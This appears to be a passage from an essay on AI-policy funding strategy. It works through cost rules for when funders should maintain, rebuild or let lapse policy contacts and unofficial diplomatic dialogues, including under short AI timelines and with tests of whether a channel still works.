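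The model also doesn't separate upkeep from new building, which is a more basic problem for our purpose. A dollar spent on calling an old contact and a dollar spent on meeting a new one both enter through x, and neither changes λ. To separate them, the model would have to let upkeep lower the part of λ that comes from disuse.

Cook and Corlouer also tried a second model, in which the funder has a stock of skills, people, trust and other resources that can grow. The funder can use up some of this stock for immediate benefit, for example by asking policymakers for favours. This is close to Robertson's view of goodwill as a scarce resource. The stock grows fastest when nobody draws on it. Neither model includes a way for the funder to slow the loss by staying in touch.

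### When a year of upkeep pays

A simpler rule is more useful for a single relationship. Suppose upkeep costs m a year, and a window opens in any given year with probability w. If the relationship has lapsed by then, the funder must pay R to rebuild it. With probability q, the rebuilding comes too late and the funder also loses V, the value of having access during the window.

A funder who keeps the relationship going pays m every year. One who lets it lapse pays nothing in most years, but in a year with a window pays R and loses qV on average. The average yearly cost of lapsing is therefore w(R + qV), and upkeep pays when

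m < w(R + qV).

For example, an unofficial dialogue might cost $200,000 a year, enough for about one meeting. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000. If rebuilding the dialogue would cost $600,000, the result depends on w as follows.

| Yearly chance of a window | Average upkeep bill before a window | Upkeep pays if qV is above |
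|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.0 million | $3.4 million |
| 10% | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |
| 20% | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| 33% | $0.6 million | zero |

At 10%, the savings from not having to rebuild cover less than a third of the cost of upkeep. The danger of being late has to justify the rest. Discounting future costs doesn't change the comparison, because it reduces the cost of upkeep and the cost of lapsing by the same proportion.

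Advocates may be too hopeful about w. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, the political scientist Steven Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and one spin a day. With one bullet, that is a 1.8% chance a year, and qV would have to exceed $10 million to justify upkeep. Teles was illustrating the role of luck, not estimating a rate, but a funder who thinks windows are that rare should let most dialogues lapse.

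Upkeep is easier to justify for contacts within one country. The earlier estimate for 20 officials was $42,000 a year, or $420,000 over an average ten-year wait. If rebuilding those contacts would take an analyst a full year, at $150,000, upkeep is worth funding when qV exceeds the difference of $270,000.

The case for continuous upkeep is weaker when a window's date is known. Founders Pledge describes a dialogue that continues for four years under an uninterested president so that the next administration doesn't have to start over. At $200,000 a year, that costs $800,000. A funder could instead let the dialogue lapse and start rebuilding it a year before the election, for $600,000 and with little risk of being late. The case for upkeep is strongest for windows that nobody can predict, such as those that follow an AI accident.

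### How large are q and V?

The chance of being late depends partly on the funder. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post calling for donors who can act faster than large foundations, reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. If windows last two years on average, as periods of political will did in the earlier example, rebuilding that takes six months would finish too late 22% of the time. Waiting four and a half months for the grant first raises that to 35%. If V is $5 million, qV rises from $1.1 million to $1.8 million, which is above the $1.4 million line.

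In that example, slow grantmaking is the only reason upkeep is worth funding. A funder could get much of the same benefit by approving an emergency rebuilding grant in advance, which costs almost nothing until a window opens.

V, the most a funder would pay for access on the day the window opens, is harder to estimate. Suppose a funder values a good law on testing AI models at $500 million and thinks access would raise the chance of getting it by one percentage point. V is then $5 million. If access adds only half a percentage point, V is $2.5 million, and with a 35% chance of being late, upkeep is no longer worth the money. No one can tell half a point from a whole one in advance, so funders can use the rule to reject poor cases but not to decide close ones.

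This calculation is also easy to abuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) examines the common argument that under-preparing for AGI costs more than over-preparing, and warns that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Similarly, a high enough value for a law can justify any spending on upkeep. A funder can limit this by using the same value for the law when judging every grant aimed at it, so that an inflated figure favours competing grants as much as upkeep.

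### What survives without upkeep

The rule so far assumes that a lapsed relationship is worth nothing, although many dormant ties can be revived. Let s be the chance that a quick call restores a lapsed relationship in time, with no rebuilding. Lapsing then costs anything only in the remaining cases, and upkeep pays when

m < w(1 − s)(R + qV).

For the $200,000 dialogue with a 10% chance of a window, qV now has to exceed $3.4 million if half of such relationships would revive, and $9.4 million if four in five would, up from $1.4 million before.

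This should make funders sceptical of paying for regular contact between former close colleagues. The estimate of s should be lower for a busy month or a risky favour, and very low for a channel whose only organiser has left.

### New relationships face a higher bar

Now suppose the relationship doesn't exist yet. A funder can build it during the idle years or wait for a window. Waiting costs R when the window opens, plus the risk of being late. Building early costs R as well, followed by upkeep. Since the funder pays R either way if a window eventually comes, it cancels out, and building early pays only when

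m < w · qV.

In the example, qV has to exceed $2 million to justify starting a new relationship, but only $1.4 million to justify keeping an existing one. If qV falls between those figures, a funder should keep an old dialogue but not start an identical new one. Kerr and colleagues described this entry-cost effect in corporate lobbying.

The old and new relationships are rarely identical, though. Suppose q is 0.3. An old contact in an office that has lost its authority might offer a V of $4 million, so qV is $1.2 million, too little to justify upkeep. A new contact in the office that gained the authority might offer a V of $10 million, so qV is $3 million, enough to justify building early. The advantage of incumbency in this example is worth $600,000, less than the $1.8 million difference in qV.

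Grantmakers' time is also limited. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, the organisation expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main funding partner. The post says that finding gaps and recruiting people to fill them takes far more staff time per dollar than dealing with applications. At that scale, the week a grantmaker spends considering a $200,000 grant is significant even though the sum is trivial.

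This favours upkeep if renewals are quick because the grantmaker already knows the organiser. It could also lead a large funder to neglect small grants of every kind. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced $160 million for a single new research organisation, enough to fund the example dialogue for 800 years. Such a funder might do best to give a modest sum to someone who specialises in small renewals.

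### Short AI timelines

People who expect AGI soon (those with "short timelines") often conclude there is no time left for slow relationship-building. The arithmetic partly supports this. Let h be the yearly chance that governance stops mattering before a window opens, for instance because a company has already deployed AGI and nobody can change the outcome.

The rule for existing relationships does not change. A higher h makes it less likely that the access will ever be useful, but it also means fewer years of paying for it, and the two effects cancel. A new relationship is different because the funder pays R at the start and may never get to use it. Building early now pays only when

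m + hR < w · qV.

| Assumptions | Keeping an old dialogue pays if qV is above | Building a new one early pays if qV is above |
|---|---|---|
| w = 10%, h = 0 | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |
| w = 10%, h = 20% | $1.4 million | $3.2 million |
| w = 25%, h = 20% | $0.2 million | $1.3 million |

The last row is there because short timelines probably raise w too. More capable AI systems may cause more accidents and alarm, and so open more windows. Short timelines also leave less time to rebuild, which raises q. They can therefore strengthen the case for both kinds of spending, but they widen the advantage of existing relationships, especially over new ones that take three years to become useful. At a 20% chance a year that such a new relationship no longer matters, the odds that it becomes useful in time are about even.

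Cook and Corlouer reached a similar conclusion about urgency with a different method. When they assumed a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, the best plan was to spend roughly 25% to 35% of capital a year in the 2020s, about half of it on influence. When they assumed a 50% chance by 2050, the best rate was roughly 5% to 15%. Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs and found that the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. That was still above the 3% or less that he and Corlouer thought the field was spending.

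They also found that influence which fades quickly can be a reason to spend early, if research is a poor substitute for it. This is presumably because funders couldn't afford to hold influence for decades, so the money does most good by covering the possibility that AGI comes soon, even though the influence will have gone if AGI comes later. An earlier post, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, modelled spending on research and recommended slower spending, at about 3% of capital a year once the median date for AGI was within a few decades.

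Competition is another reason to act soon. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, which urges employees of AI companies to donate early, estimates that AI safety advocates spend only about $10 million a year on influencing US policy. It adds that AI industry figures had announced plans to spend more than $100 million opposing regulation. It also predicts that influence will become more expensive as voters start to care about AI, because politicians will then follow public opinion and donors will matter less. But those politicians will still need someone to work out the details of policy, and may turn to experts they already know.

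A reader of that post objected that donors will be wiser in a year and may regret what they funded today. This is a better argument against new building than against upkeep, because a funder who pays $600,000 for a new dialogue commits to a guess about which country or office will matter. Paying for one more year of an old dialogue lets the funder change their mind next year, whereas letting it lapse for a year may be hard to undo.

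### Keeping the office when the person leaves

All these rules rest on the assumption that money can preserve a relationship, which is only partly true. In the earlier example, 20 contacts leave their posts at a rate of 0.33 a year, so only about 5 remain after four years even with perfect upkeep. If disuse would also remove contacts at a rate of 0.2 a year, then 20 · e^(−2.12), or about 2, remain without upkeep.

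Four years of coffees and briefing notes have therefore kept three contacts. If half of the contacts still in post would answer a call even after the relationship had lapsed, the upkeep has gained only one or two.

To keep 20 useful contacts, an institute has to replace six or seven of them every year. If winning each successor's trust takes 40 hours of meetings and tailored notes in the first year, replacements take about 264 hours a year, more than the 240 hours estimated earlier for regular conversations with all 20 contacts. Most of the upkeep a funder pays for would then be building new relationships.

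For this reason, the m in the rule must include the cost of finding successors. The funder should also ask about offices rather than particular people. An institute could list the 20 posts that matter most for AI policy and report each year how many of the current holders it knows. That number can stay at 20 even if every post changes hands. An institute that reports only how warmly its old contacts speak of it may know just five of the current holders.

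### Judging grantees in years without results

Even if upkeep is worth paying for, a funder has to know whether it is getting any. In an idle year, a funder can't tell a superb policy institute from a useless one by counting the laws each helped pass.

Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that results are a poor guide for funders even in busy years. American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on greenhouse gas emissions both had years of work, large budgets and support from business. In 2010 health care reform became law, but the emissions cap never reached a vote in the Senate. They suggested that the difference may have been mostly luck. They added that a cause can be off the agenda for decades and return without warning, so funders should keep paying for quiet work even when the cause gets little attention.

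Teles and Schmitt's most radical suggestion was to evaluate advocates instead of individual acts of advocacy. A funder would look at whether an organisation notices political changes early, understands its opponents and can change tactics. It would also find out whom others in the field listen to, allowing for rivals who judge too harshly and friends who judge too kindly. Many conservative foundations evaluated advocates by having staff read their grantees' work rather than demand long reports about it. Teles and Schmitt also pointed out that losing young staff to more prominent organisations can be a sign of success, which is especially relevant to an institute whose former analysts now work in government.

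Part of this advice is hard to act on because it could protect almost any organisation. Even one with no contacts and no ideas can claim to be keeping its work going until conditions improve.

Judging a whole set of grants together helps a little. If each of ten relationships has an independent 10% chance of a window every year, each has a 59% chance of having none in five years, but the chance that all ten have none is about 0.5%. After five years, a funder should have some evidence about whether its grantees can use a window, though from fewer separate cases than if the windows were independent, since a single AI accident may open several at once.

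Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* presents a more structured method, a framework that scores projects on nine conditions, from effective champions to favourable timing, to aid expert judgement. Every upkeep grant would score badly on timing in an idle year, so a funder using such a framework should leave that score out when comparing upkeep grants with each other.

Counting activity is worse. Teles told Firetail that measures such as report downloads and retweets reflect donors' anxiety to see some trail leading to a policy change. He saw more value in the measures an organisation uses to improve its own work, but worried that these turn into an audit once the donor looks at them. If a funder rewards the number of meetings with officials, analysts will hold more meetings, and the officials may get tired of them.

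A funder can judge an institute by the work it has ready. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests using periods of low government interest to draft regulation that isn't politically possible yet, so that it is available when an incident changes minds. She also recommends work that serves a government's other aims, such as preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks on essential services. Both kinds of work produce documents that a funder can read.

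A drill would test the relationships as well. The funder could describe an invented accident, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers, and give the institute two days to write a two-page proposal and name the five officials it would call first. Someone would check whether those five still hold the relevant posts, and the institute would send each a small, genuine question. The drill would take a few days a year, and an institute relying on its past reputation would find it hard to fake.

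### Telling a channel from a ritual

For dialogues between countries, Founders Pledge recommends looking at how important the subject is, whether the organiser can bring the right people together, and how ideas will reach officials. On the American side, it favours organisers who can attract both Republicans and Democrats. These criteria are sensible for choosing a dialogue, but an old dialogue can meet them on paper long after it has stopped being useful. The following signs, drawn mostly from the histories of earlier dialogues, are better evidence of its present condition.

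| | Usable channel | Ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Between meetings | Someone answers a technical question within days | Nobody writes until the next invitation |
| In the room | People explain their reasons and disagree with their own side | Delegates read out positions their governments have published |
| Attendance | People with access to officials keep coming | Each delegation is less senior than the last |
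| Afterwards | Officials ask follow-up questions | The organiser files a report |

A new dialogue will look like a ritual at first, as the nuclear talks in Beijing did for several years, so the trend in its scores matters more than the score at any one meeting.

The first row is the easiest to test. Suppose an organiser sends the other side a small, real question every three months, such as how a term in a new regulation translates. If 80% of these questions get an answer in a healthy channel and 30% do in a ritual one, the chance of getting at least five answers to eight questions over two years is 94% in the healthy channel and 6% in the ritual one. The response rates are invented, but they show that a cheap test can separate the two fairly well. The test can't show what would happen in a crisis, when the people who usually answer may need permission to reply.

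Founders Pledge gives one example of a channel that worked under pressure. In 2020, parts of China's military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American defence official told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through unofficial dialogues. Their concern reached Pentagon leaders, who used the official telephone link to tell Beijing that no attack was coming. This account rests on one unnamed source, but funders should ask organisers for this kind of evidence, in confidence if necessary.

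Founders Pledge leaves open how a funder can promise several years of money and still hold the organiser to account. A funder could make a three-year grant that continues as long as the channel passes tests like these, whether or not the governments agree on anything. The funder should decide when some of the questions go out, because an organiser who knows the date can ask a friend to reply.

### Relationships to let go

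The 2020 warning went through other dialogues because the Pentagon had stopped paying for the Beijing and Hawaii nuclear talks the year before. This is a reason to keep some unofficial channels open, but not all of them. If each channel has an independent 50% chance of working when someone needs it, the first adds 50 percentage points to the chance that a message gets through, and the fourth adds about 6. Founders Pledge lists the right number of dialogues as an unanswered question, and the value of any one dialogue depends on what others exist.

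Other relationships that funders could let lapse are easier to identify. A political appointee with six months left in office will be gone before most policy windows open, so an analyst may get more from meeting the likely successor. A coalition that formed against a single bill may have nothing left to coordinate, and its members can still contact each other without it.

Funders can also pay for partial upkeep. Suppose that for $20,000 a year, an organiser could keep the contact list and shared definitions up to date and hold one video call, and that this gives a 60% chance of reviving the dialogue in time. With a 10% chance of a window each year, and assuming total neglect would leave nothing to revive, partial upkeep is worth funding if R + qV exceeds about $333,000. The $600,000 cost of rebuilding alone exceeds that. Full upkeep would cost another $180,000 a year and raise the chance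 of revival by only 40 percentage points, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if R + qV exceeds $4.5 million.

The 60% figure may be optimistic. Most of a dialogue's budget goes on staff, so an organiser who loses nine-tenths of that budget will need another job. The funder would have to find someone who can do the remaining work alongside other employment, such as a university researcher who already visits the other country.

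When a dialogue is going to end because the money has run out, the organiser should tell the other side so. Delegates in Beijing who hear nothing may reasonably assume that Washington told the Americans to stay away. In the dialogue's last months, the organiser can also write down what each side meant by its main terms, which questions remain open and who is willing to take a call.
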